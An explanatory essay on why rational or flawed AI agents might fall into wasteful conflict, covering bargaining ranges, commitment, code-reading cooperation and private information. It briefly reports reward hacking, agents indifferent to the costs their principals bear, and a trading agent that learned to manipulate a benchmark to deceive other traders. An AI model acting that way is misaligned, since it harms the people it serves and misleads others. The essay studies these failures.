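# Flawed AI agents, rational AI agents and the causes of wasteful conflict

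## Rational agents, flawed agents and wasteful conflict

Wasteful conflict is any outcome, from failed talks to open war, that leaves every party worse off than another outcome they could have reached. Political scientists and economists have long studied it in wars and labour disputes. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took it up later, as they began to build AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. These agents often act on somebody's behalf, so they must deal with other agents and with people who want something different.

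Wasteful conflict is puzzling because a fight uses up something the parties could have shared. Both sides suffer losses whoever wins, and both usually know this beforehand. An agent capable of fighting well should also be able to notice this and look for a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from reaching a prewar agreement that would spare them losses they know are coming. He sorted the usual answers into three groups. Leaders may be irrational, they may order wars that mainly harm other people, or they may weigh the losses correctly and fight anyway. Each answer has a counterpart among AI agents.

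### A prize worth 100

Suppose two agents, A and B, contest a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B takes it with probability 0.4. Fighting costs each of them 10, win or lose. The expected value of a fight is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

- for A, 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- for B, 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

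A should refuse anything below 50 and B anything below 30, which leaves at most 70 for A. Any division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. The range is 20 wide because the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20. If each side had a more destructive weapon, the range would be wider.

In Fearon's general form, if A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> (as fractions of the prize), then both sides prefer a settlement to fighting when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This result needs only modest assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the parties disagree about it. The parties must not enjoy gambling for its own sake; if they dislike risk, the range gets wider, since A may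 then prefer a certain 48 to a gamble worth 50 on average. The prize must also be divisible, though a side payment or a lottery can often substitute for dividing it.

A's expected 50 from fighting should be compared with what A could get from a settlement. Many explanations of particular wars compare it only with getting nothing, and conclude that fighting is worth it for A. Suppose they fight and A wins, leaving A with 90 and B with −10. If B had handed over the entire prize without fighting, A would have had 100 and B would have had 0, so even the loser of a war would have done better to surrender the prize at the start.

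Economists call an outcome efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Every division of the prize is efficient, including the one that gives A everything, so an efficient outcome can be very unfair. A fight is inefficient because it leaves 80 to divide instead of 100. Efficiency doesn't distinguish between outcomes when one side's gain is always the other's loss, but such situations are rare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that if players only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two choices each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common.

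### Two small games

The prize example assumes that the agents can make a deal and keep it. But game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, often uses "non-cooperative" games, in which players cannot make binding agreements. The best-known prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily efficient.

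The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard demonstration. In the usual story, two suspects decide whether to confess, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a more everyday version. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both. Each decides whether to give their cap away or keep it, without a binding promise from the other. If each values the cap they own at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with Bill's first.

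| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So he keeps his cap, and Rose, in the same position, keeps hers. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves them with 1 each, though both would rather have had the 2 each they would get by giving. Bill does better by keeping whatever Rose does, so judging her more accurately would not be enough to get him out of this outcome.

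Chicken is a different kind of trap, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The same structure can arise inside the bargaining range. Suppose A and B can each hold firm or give way. If both give way, they split the prize 60 to 40. If only one holds firm, that agent gets 8 more than its share of that split. If both hold firm, they fight. A's payoff is listed first.

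| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 60, 40 | 52, 48 |
| **A holds firm** | 68, 32 | 50, 30 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent holds firm and the other gives way. Both equilibria are efficient, but each agent prefers the one in which it holds firm. An agent that holds firm gains 8 if the other gives way and loses 2 if the other does not, so holding firm is the better choice whenever the other is more than 20% likely to give way. If A and B each think the other is 50% likely to give way, both hold firm and they fight.

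Neither miscalculated, and each did the best thing given what it expected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a standard of good play called rationalizability, which requires only that a choice be the best response to some belief a player could reasonably hold about the others. Holding firm meets this standard. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because it requires each player's choice to be the best response to what the others actually do.

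### Two meanings of "rational"

Whether rational agents fight depends a good deal on what "rational" means, and AI researchers have not agreed on a definition. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and found several definitions in use, many of them borrowed from economics, philosophy or psychology. Arguments about conflict mostly use two of these definitions.

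In the thinner sense, a rational agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value given its own goals and beliefs. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses the word this way when discussing AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's). Bill and Rose, who miss a trade they both want, are rational in this sense, and so are the agents who crash in Chicken.

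Other writers have in mind an idealised agent that can also bind itself to agreements, prove what it knows, and reason correctly about other agents. We call such an agent sufficiently rational. With these abilities, Bill could bind himself to give up his cap on condition that Rose has bound herself to give up hers; she could do the same, and they would swap. An agent with a 0.6 chance of winning could prove it, which helps because every weak agent has a reason to claim to be strong. Two agents who predicted each other correctly would not both hold firm in Chicken.

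So the claim that rational agents never fight is false in the thin sense of "rational" and nearly true by definition in the strong sense. People who disagree about the claim are often both right, because they are talking about different kinds of agent.

This still leaves open whether real AI agents will acquire the extra abilities, and whether those abilities are enough. Clifton thinks the ability to commit and to disclose would not be enough by itself, because an agent may have to commit to a demand while still unsure what the other side will commit to. A defender of the ideal can answer that correct reasoning about others includes predicting their commitments. But if each agent's best commitment depends on the other's, it is not obvious that both can make the prediction first.

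Even the thin meaning is hard to satisfy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish perfect rationality from bounded optimality. Perfect rationality requires the best choice at every step, which is out of reach in most environments. Bounded optimality requires an agent to do as well as any other could with the same computing resources. A boundedly optimal agent might still miss a settlement because it ran out of time to find it. If every shortfall from perfection counted as a flaw, nearly every agent would be flawed, so the label needs a narrower meaning to be useful.

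### Beliefs, procedures and goals

In the prize example, if B turns down an offer of 40 even though a fight is worth only 30 to it, at least three things could have gone wrong.

B may have distorted beliefs and think it is stronger than the evidence warrants. It may have accurate beliefs but a poor decision procedure, such as a rule never to accept less than half, which here leaves it 10 worse off on average. Or it may have an unintended goal. For example, its designers may have wanted it to get as much of the prize as possible, but training left it caring only about how many fights it wins. No division of the prize adds to that count, but a fight does with probability 0.4.

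The refusal looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better evidence should help an agent with distorted beliefs, and more computation or a better rule should help one that decides badly. None of these helps an agent with the wrong goal, and greater competence could make matters worse, since B would become better at getting into the fights it wants.

A mis-specified agent has a goal its designers did not intend, but it may still pursue that goal with perfect rationality. According to a commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a system that reward hacks, earning a high score in a way its designers did not intend, pursues a "stupid" goal with perfectly good means-end reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly argue in their survey that some answers from large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, look irrational because people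 judge them by measures other than the goals on which developers trained the models.

Distorted beliefs are harder to classify. In the thin sense of "rational", an agent with a false belief is still rational if it chooses well given that belief. Fearon applies a stricter standard from the game theorist John Harsanyi, under which rational agents with the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. By that standard, B's inflated view of its strength is irrational unless B knows something A does not. The table below follows the stricter standard and counts a choice as unsound if either the beliefs or the procedure behind it is at fault.

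| | Intended goal | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound choice** | A self-driving car shares the road smoothly with other autonomous cars | A game-playing program finds a way to run up its score that its designers did not want |
| **Unsound choice** | The same car misjudges a human driver who edges forward at a junction | A purchasing agent that has learned to value quick deals over good ones misreads a bluff and gets no deal |

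The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but the example of the cars comes from Dafoe and colleagues, who report that self-driving vehicles which performed well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble adapting to assertive human drivers. They also describe a well-documented tendency of machine-learning algorithms to find unintended solutions, which is the pattern in the top right-hand cell.

### Who pays for a conflict

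So far, A and B have suffered the losses from their own fights. But an AI agent typically acts for someone else, whom economists call its principal, and the principal may be the one who suffers them. Clifton therefore separates conflict that is harmful by the agents' own standards from conflict that is harmful by ours.

Suppose that each fight still costs each side 10, but the principals pay and the agents ignore the cost. Fighting is now worth 60 to A and 40 to B. The bargaining range, which was 20 wide, has shrunk to the single division of 60 to 40, and if the agents are indifferent to risk they have no reason to prefer even that to a fight. A fight wastes nothing by the agents' own standards, but it leaves their principals 20 poorer in total. These agents resemble the leaders in Fearon's second group, who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, and their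 reasoning might be free of errors.

An agent might also want the conflict itself, out of something like spite. Either way, appealing to the agents' shared interest in avoiding waste will not protect the people they serve, because the agents may have no such interest.

Making each agent faithful to its principal would correct this fault, so A would again count the 10, but it would not settle the contest for the prize. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and its agent "vertical" coordination, and the relation between different principals, each with preferences that count, "horizontal" coordination. Two entirely loyal agents could still fight each other on their principals' behalf, as two loyal generals can.

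There are three main views of why capable agents would end up in wasteful conflict. The most optimistic view holds that sufficiently rational agents do not fight, because they can always find a division that both prefer to fighting and commit to it. A second view, which builds on Fearon's work, holds that even agents who reason well can fight, because they may be unable to prove their strength, trust a promise or coordinate on one of many possible settlements. The third view emphasizes flaws such as overconfidence, bad decision rules and spiteful goals, and expects them to cause conflicts that better agents would have avoided.

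## The view that sufficiently rational agents do not fight

In a 2017 online discussion about how AI systems might cooperate, one participant argued that two advanced agents would always end up at war, because each could fake any evidence it offered about its own goals. Another replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would estimate each side's chance of winning and divide the resources in that proportion instead of fighting.

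In the prize example, A and B would settle at 60 to 40, in line with their chances of winning, and each would be 10 better off than if they fought.

The defender of this view admitted to setting a high bar for "sufficiently rational", which included the ability to make binding commitments, and conceded that bargaining between AI systems is a very hard problem that people know almost nothing about. The defender was still confident, reasoning that both sides want to avoid the waste, so a theory of rationality on which they predictably fail to avoid it is a bad theory. Clever agents would replace it with a better one. That is a fair demand to make of a theory, but it doesn't show that any theory can meet it. The case for the view therefore depends on the methods such agents could use.

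### Agreeing on who would win

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 0.7 chance of winning. Each then expects a fight to be worth 60, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. Their estimates add up to 1.4, so at least one is wrong.

The obvious remedy is for the agents to share information until they agree. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann supports this. It shows that if two rational agents start from the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their opinions must match. But agents built by different people may start from different priors. The defender answered by treating a disagreement about probabilities as a disagreement about values, which agents can bargain over. For example, an agent that thinks a coin is 90% likely to land heads makes the same bets as an agent that thinks it is 50% likely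 but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads. A critic replied that this rescaling gets complicated once consequences interact, and that each agent would have to know the other's goals to rescale.

A second remedy works even if A and B never agree on who would win. They could run a simulated war, or fight a real one over 1% of the resources, and commit in advance to letting the result decide who gets the whole prize. If the simulation costs each of them 1, and each still thinks it has a 0.7 probability of winning, each expects to get 69 from the simulation and 60 from a full-scale war, so both should prefer the simulation. This is a strong argument because it covers overconfidence as well as honest disagreement. The remedy requires a simulation that both sides trust and a loser who cannot go back on the promise.

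### Merging into one agent

The defender proposed that two AI systems could agree on the design of a joint successor, build it somewhere both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. The loser could not then go back on its promise, because it would no longer exist as a separate agent. Clifton calls this kind of deal, in which the parties create a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, a "value handshake".

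The successor's goal would be a weighted sum of the two original goals. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome serves A and B, the successor chooses the outcome with the highest value of

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that A and B settle by bargaining. Whatever the successor chooses will be efficient. If some other outcome were better for A and no worse for B, it would have a higher sum, and the successor would have chosen it instead.

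The weight *w* does not always equal A's share of the prize. Suppose A and B value the prize in proportion to how much of it they get. If *w* is 0.6, each unit counts for 0.6 if A gets it and 0.4 if B does, so the successor gives all 100 to A. It chooses a 60 to 40 split only if extra units matter less to an agent that already has a lot. For instance, if value grows with the logarithm of the amount, the sum 0.6 log *x* + 0.4 log(100 − *x*) is highest when A's share *x* is 60. Otherwise, A and B have to write the split directly into the successor's goal.

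In this scheme, weapons affect the weights even though nobody uses them. If B could destroy half of what A cares about, B gets a larger weight. A critic objected that this gives both sides a reason to arm before they meet, and an arms race can turn into a war. The defender replied that the agents would predict what each would lose in an arms race and include that in the bargain too, without running the race. That would avoid a lot of waste, but each agent would have to predict accurately what the other could have built.

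The defender also accepted that an agent that could switch off its rival without losing anything would have no reason to merge with it. Even if the view is right that sufficiently rational agents avoid waste, the weaker agent may still be switched off.

The gradual transfer of resources is risky because either side might stop halfway. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a similar problem, which they call disarmament. Two players take turns verifiably giving up some of their options, and each continues because that induces the other to continue. The players have to order the steps so that neither ever gains by stopping. Some games have no such order, and finding out whether a particular game has one is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the game grows. If players can also give up particular ways of randomising, a cooperative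 result is always attainable. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this is more natural for software than for people, since two programs could take turns adding lines of code that rule those choices out.

### Programs that read each other's code

Merging is a drastic way to make a promise binding. Two agents that can inspect each other's source code may be able to cooperate without merging.

In the earlier example, Bill and Rose would each get 2 by swapping caps but end up with 1. Suppose each submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other before it decides. The simplest cooperative program gives its owner's cap away if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise keeps it. If both submit this program, both get 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap and she gets at most 1. The same is true for Bill, so neither can gain by switching programs,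 and both submitting this one is a Nash equilibrium in which they swap.

This program is fragile, since a single different character stops the swap. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI systems serving different principals may need quite different code. They describe two sturdier designs.

Barasz and colleagues, and later Critch, studied programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets them cooperate despite this circularity. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of X existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. The programs can prove this conditional by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove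 X, so both cooperate, even if they are written differently.

The same theorem helps with the trust that merging requires. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses the theorem to construct a program that decides whether to accept another program as its successor. The constructed program accepts itself, modified versions of itself and any program it can prove will win.

Oesterheld's own design replaces proof with simulation. The program gives unconditionally with probability 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 1% chance of stopping, so the chain ends after 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain gives, and every program above copies it. Rose cannot gain by submitting a program that always keeps, because Bill's program would then give only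 1% of the time. She would average 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, compared with 2 when both programs give.

These designs assume that the code on display is the code that runs, which the pessimist in the 2017 discussion doubted. One answer is to build the program under joint supervision. The designs also assume that reading the other program carries no penalty. Garrabrant's *Prisoners' Dilemma with Costs to Modeling* showed that even a small penalty for modelling the other program breaks the equilibrium between two plain proof-seekers. If Bill's program checks hers, Rose does best to submit one that always gives, since it earns the same 2 and avoids the penalty. But Bill's best reply to that is a program that always keeps.

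An agent that meets a near-copy of itself might not need to read anything. If Bill and Rose use the same software trained on the same data, each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and that giving is therefore better. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it should expect given that it acts that way, so it should give. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what the act brings about, so it should keep, because its choice does not cause the other agent's. People rarely face this case, but software is easy to copy, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect AI agents to meet their own copies in practice.

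### Promises that depend on other promises

Code-reading is one way to make a conditional commitment, a promise whose content depends on what the other side has promised. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) works out how much such promises can achieve. They can lead to an infinite regress, where I promise to give if you promise to give if I promise to give. The paper's model avoids this by using simple commitment devices. Commitment is also voluntary in the model, so either player can decline and play the original game.

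They proved that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every result that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by some choice or lottery over choices, and each player must get at least as much as it could guarantee on its own. Bill and Rose can each guarantee 1 by keeping, so the swap, which gives each of them 2, qualifies.

The theorem covers much less attractive deals as well as the fair one. For example, Bill and Rose might flip a coin and both give if it lands heads, while only Bill gives if it lands tails. Bill then averages 1 and Rose averages 2.5. The theorem also covers ending up with no swap. It therefore shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but does not show that the players will find one and agree on it. Clifton notes that the result also depends on complete information, so neither player can be hiding its strength or its goals.

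Forges dropped that assumption in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). When players have private information, conditional commitments can support only results in which nobody gains by pretending to have different information. Sometimes no efficient result meets this condition. In the classic example, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good. Each has a reason to misstate it, so they will sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

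### Disclosing a secret in exchange for a promise

DiGiovanni and Clifton closed much of this gap in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* by letting agents reveal a secret on condition that the other side has made a suitable promise. They already knew that agents who can prove what they know often reveal it unprompted. The strongest agents disclose to get better terms, then the next strongest disclose to avoid looking weak, and so on until silence implies weakness. But strong agents may stay silent when the evidence of their strength would also be useful to an opponent.

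Suppose A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. B doubts that the weapon exists and still puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects a fight to be worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and B expects it to be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. These add up to 120, more than the prize of 100, so no division of the prize satisfies both. A could show B the weapon, but B would then build a defence against it and A's chance would drop back to 0.4, so A keeps the weapon secret and they fight.

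Now suppose B promises, before it sees anything, not to use what it learns against A and to divide the prize according to whatever strength A can prove. If A has the weapon, they divide the prize 80 to 20, which is better than fighting for both, since a fight would then be worth only 10 to B. If A doesn't have the weapon, they divide it 40 to 60, and B again gets 10 more than it would by fighting. B doesn't have to decide whether to believe A, because the promise is better for B than fighting in both cases.

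Clifton reports that agents who can both disclose and commit conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give examples in which the ability to disclose unconditionally would not be enough. If agents who seem to have these abilities still fight over private information, then either conditional disclosure was not feasible or they failed to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium.

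Feasibility is a demanding assumption, since A has to prove its strength and B has to make a promise it cannot later break. Clifton suggests that AI agents could send copies of themselves to inspect each other. The copies would report only the facts needed for a deal, so B would never learn the weapon's design. Human governments have no equivalent, which is one reason to think AI agents might bargain better than states.

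### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

An agent can also use commitment to coerce its counterpart. If it can bind itself to an extreme demand first, the counterpart may feel forced to accept, so both have a reason to hurry. Researchers call this a commitment race.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to committed opponents need to fear such races. He has long been suspicious of the standard theory, and he developed an alternative, timeless decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would be stuck in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Clifton cites his approach as a way for agents with different standards of fairness to bargain.

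Suppose two players have 10 dollars to divide. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The responder thinks 5 dollars each is fair, but the demander insists on 6. Always accepting would reward the demand, but the whole 10 dollars is lost whenever the responder refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding 6 dollars earns slightly less on average than the 5 dollars the demander could have had by asking for a fair share.

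More generally, the responder accepts a demand of *d* with a probability just under 5/*d*. The averages below ignore the "just under".

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 56% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The demander gains nothing by demanding too much, however early or firmly it commits. But when it demands 6 dollars, an average of 1.67 dollars is lost, and the responder bears practically all of it. The loss is the same whether the demander is a bully or sincerely believes that 6 dollars is fair.

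The responder would also get more from a demander of 6 by giving in, which yields 4 rather than an average of 3.33. The rule benefits the responder only if it changes what people demand. If a fraction *q* of those who would have asked for 6 ask for 5 instead, the responder averages 5*q* + 3.33(1 − *q*), which exceeds 4 when *q* is more than 40%. This comparison understates the benefit of the rule, because a demander who expected the responder to accept anything would ask for much more than 6.

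So a sound policy can remove the incentive to make unreasonable demands and still destroy value when someone makes them anyway. This means the claim that rational agents don't fight holds only if both parties are rational in the required sense. Yudkowsky presents the rule as an example of how a solution should behave, and says he cannot derive it from first principles.

### Committing without looking

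*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gives a different reason for optimism. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AI systems far more capable than people, that may be too far apart to communicate and so learn about each other through simulation. The essay argues that they don't have to rush to commit. An agent needs to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can decide when to look. It can therefore put off simulating the other side until it has taken the time to choose a moderate demand and committed to it.

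If two agents dividing a pie each commit to taking 49%, they both get it, and they can use backup commitments to divide the rest. If each commits to 51%, the demands overlap slightly. The essay proposes that each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment triggers another, but they shrink at each round, and both agents end up with 47%. In general, if both demand 50 + *k* per cent, each ends up with 50 − 3*k*. Two demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, which is a painful loss but far from total destruction.

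The second part of the punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%. If the other agent asked for more, it would cut the first agent's share to 49%, which is as much as any smaller demand would have earned.

The author soon lost confidence in the main argument. In an early note, the author gave it a 75% chance of working, with the worry that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately before committing. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do well to make an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that locked in an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Yielding would save it from some fights without encouraging anyone to make such demands. But if agents reason this way, stubborn opponents win after all and the race may return. The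 author still thinks the scheme could prevent a small overlap from growing into a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

### Making agents competent and leaving the bargaining to them

If the view is right, designers should make AI agents competent and let them work out the correct theory of bargaining, since a superintelligence would hardly need people to teach it the mathematics. Hand-written bargaining rules could even do harm if they stopped an agent from adopting better ones.

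But "competent" has to mean more than good at pursuing a goal. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower of the two levels determines the quality of the whole service. Both agents care about that quality, just as their designers do, but each also gets a small bonus for choosing the lower level. If both choose 7, each gets a payoff of 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other then has a reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which leaves each with 2. The agents' goals are almost exactly what the designers wanted, and better calculation only makes them reach this outcome more reliably. To avoid it, they need a way to commit themselves to choosing 7.

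On this view, the useful design work is to give agents ways to commit and to prove things about themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have 10,000 dollars to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and places no value on cleaning the other town's streets. If they act separately, each cleans its own streets and gets 30,000 units of value. If both gave to climate charities, each would get 40,000. If the funds handed these decisions to AI agents with published code, the agents could make each donation conditional on the other.

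Conitzer and Oesterheld note that in the results on code-reading, people rationally choose which programs to submit, and that these results do not explain how an agent would learn to cooperate in this way by itself. Designers who want to leave the bargaining to their agents would need a learning system that discovers such strategies unaided, which Conitzer and Oesterheld list as a goal for future research.

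## The view that rational agents can still fight

Merging, code-reading and conditional disclosure all require agents that can make binding commitments or prove what they know. A second group of theorists considers agents that may lack these abilities but are rational, meaning that their beliefs fit the evidence and they always choose the option with the highest expected value. These theorists argue that such agents would still fight, so removing irrationality would not end conflict.

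This view builds on the work of Fearon, who argued that the usual explanations of war don't show what prevented a deal. For example, the lack of a world government leaves states free to attack each other, but it doesn't explain why they fight, because a state that is free to attack would still rather get what it wants without the losses.

Fearon found three explanations that do address the puzzle. A party may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. It may be unable to commit to a deal. Or the parties may be contesting something they cannot divide, though he found this less convincing than the other two.

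### Gambling on a weak opponent

In the prize example, both agents knew what a fight would cost each side. Now suppose that B's cost is either 10 or 35, and only B knows which. A still wins with probability 0.6, and A's cost is still 10. A fight is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to a low-cost B, so it will accept any demand up to 70. A fight is worth 40 − 35 = 5 to a high-cost B, so it will accept any demand up to 95. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

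If A thinks the high cost has probability 0.6, its two sensible options are as follows.

| A's demand | If B's cost is low (probability 0.4) | If B's cost is high (probability 0.6) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | 70 |
| 95 | B fights, A gets 50 on average | B accepts, A gets 95 | 77 |

A rational A demands 95, and they fight 40% of the time. A knows about this risk and has made no error. Every one of these fights is still wasteful, because A and a low-cost B would each have been 10 better off with a 60 to 40 split.

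If the high cost has probability *q*, demanding 95 earns A an average of 95*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 + 45*q*. This is more than 70 when *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Below that threshold A demands 70 and they never fight.

A and B agree throughout about who would probably win. Fearon used a model of this kind to answer the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had claimed that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In the model, uncertainty about the other side's costs is enough to cause war. Fearon also proved this more generally, for the case where B's cost can fall anywhere in a continuous range. Under fairly broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own cost of fighting is small enough.

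### Why B cannot simply tell A

A cannot learn B's cost of fighting by asking. If A lowered its demand to 70 whenever B claimed a low cost, a high-cost B would make the same claim and get 30 instead of 5. Fearon proved that talk with no direct effect on payoffs changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war, at least if A does not choose its demand at random.

He thinks German leaders faced this problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it would fight. On 18 July their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

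B would be more convincing if it did something that a high-cost agent would avoid. States mobilise troops and sign alliances partly for this reason. However, the actions that best distinguish a determined state from a bluffing one often make war more likely, since a determined state is less afraid of war. A rational state may therefore run a real risk of fighting to show that it is serious.

An agent may also want to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. Sharing this knowledge might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

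### Why better bargaining rules are not enough

The same difficulty arises in trade. Suppose a seller values a painting at 40 and a buyer values it at 50. Any price in between would benefit both. But if the seller thinks the buyer may well value it at 80, the seller can rationally ask for 70 and risk losing the sale.

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of bargaining rules, including sealed bids or a neutral mediator, can fully solve the problem. Their theorem applies when the buyer and the seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade would be worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, no rules can guarantee that they trade whenever trading would benefit both. Any rules that removed the incentive to misstate a valuation would either prevent some good trades or require outside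 money.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude from such results that general progress in AI may not remove these failures by default, because they come from the agents' incentives rather than from a lack of ability. They expect progress to help much more when agents share exactly the same goal, since those agents have no reason to mislead each other and mostly need to communicate well. When goals differ, greater capability might even make the outcome worse.

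The prize example shows how this could happen. Suppose that fighting costs A 30 rather than 10, so a fight is worth 30 to it. Demanding 95 would then earn A an average of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69. That is less than the 70 it can get for certain, so it demands 70 and there is no fight. If A becomes better at fighting and its cost drops to 10, it will switch to demanding 95 and fight 40% of the time.

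Capable agents may also become better at misleading others. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent, trained only to maximise its profits, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so deceive other traders about market conditions.

None of this rules out the optimists' methods. Hammond and colleagues themselves suggest that AI agents may find new ways to prove things to one another, because other agents can read their code. They argue that agents will not escape bargaining failures just by becoming cleverer at pursuing their own goals; someone also has to supply the means of proof and a reason to use it.

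### Deals that would not last

Agents with no secrets may still fight if one of them would later break a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

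Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and that each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did. A will therefore attack unless its peaceful share is at least 75 − 10 = 65, and B will attack unless its share is at least 55 − 10 = 45. These shares add up to 110, so no division of the prize will stop both from attacking. Yet a 60–40 split would leave each of them 10 better off than if both attacked at once.

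Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise is often this large. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage still narrows the bargaining range. If A's chance of winning were 0.65 when it struck first and 0.55 when B did, the range would be 10 wide instead of 20, leaving less room for a mistake about the other side's costs.

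A deal can also fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide this year and another next year, and a war this year would decide who gets both. A would win now with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 0.1 by next year.

- If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.
- If A waits, a fight next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so B will be able to demand the whole of that year's prize. Even if B hands over everything this year, A will get only 100.

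So A attacks. A 60 to 40 split in each year would have given A 120 and B 80, which is better for both than the 110 and 70 they can expect from war. But A cannot rely on B to offer 60 next year, when B will no longer need to.

In this example A understands B's motives perfectly. It fears the peace it will have to accept once B is stronger, not an attack by B. B could prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon interprets an old European diplomatic practice in this way. When a state gained territory, its rivals expected it to let them make matching gains, and sometimes it did.

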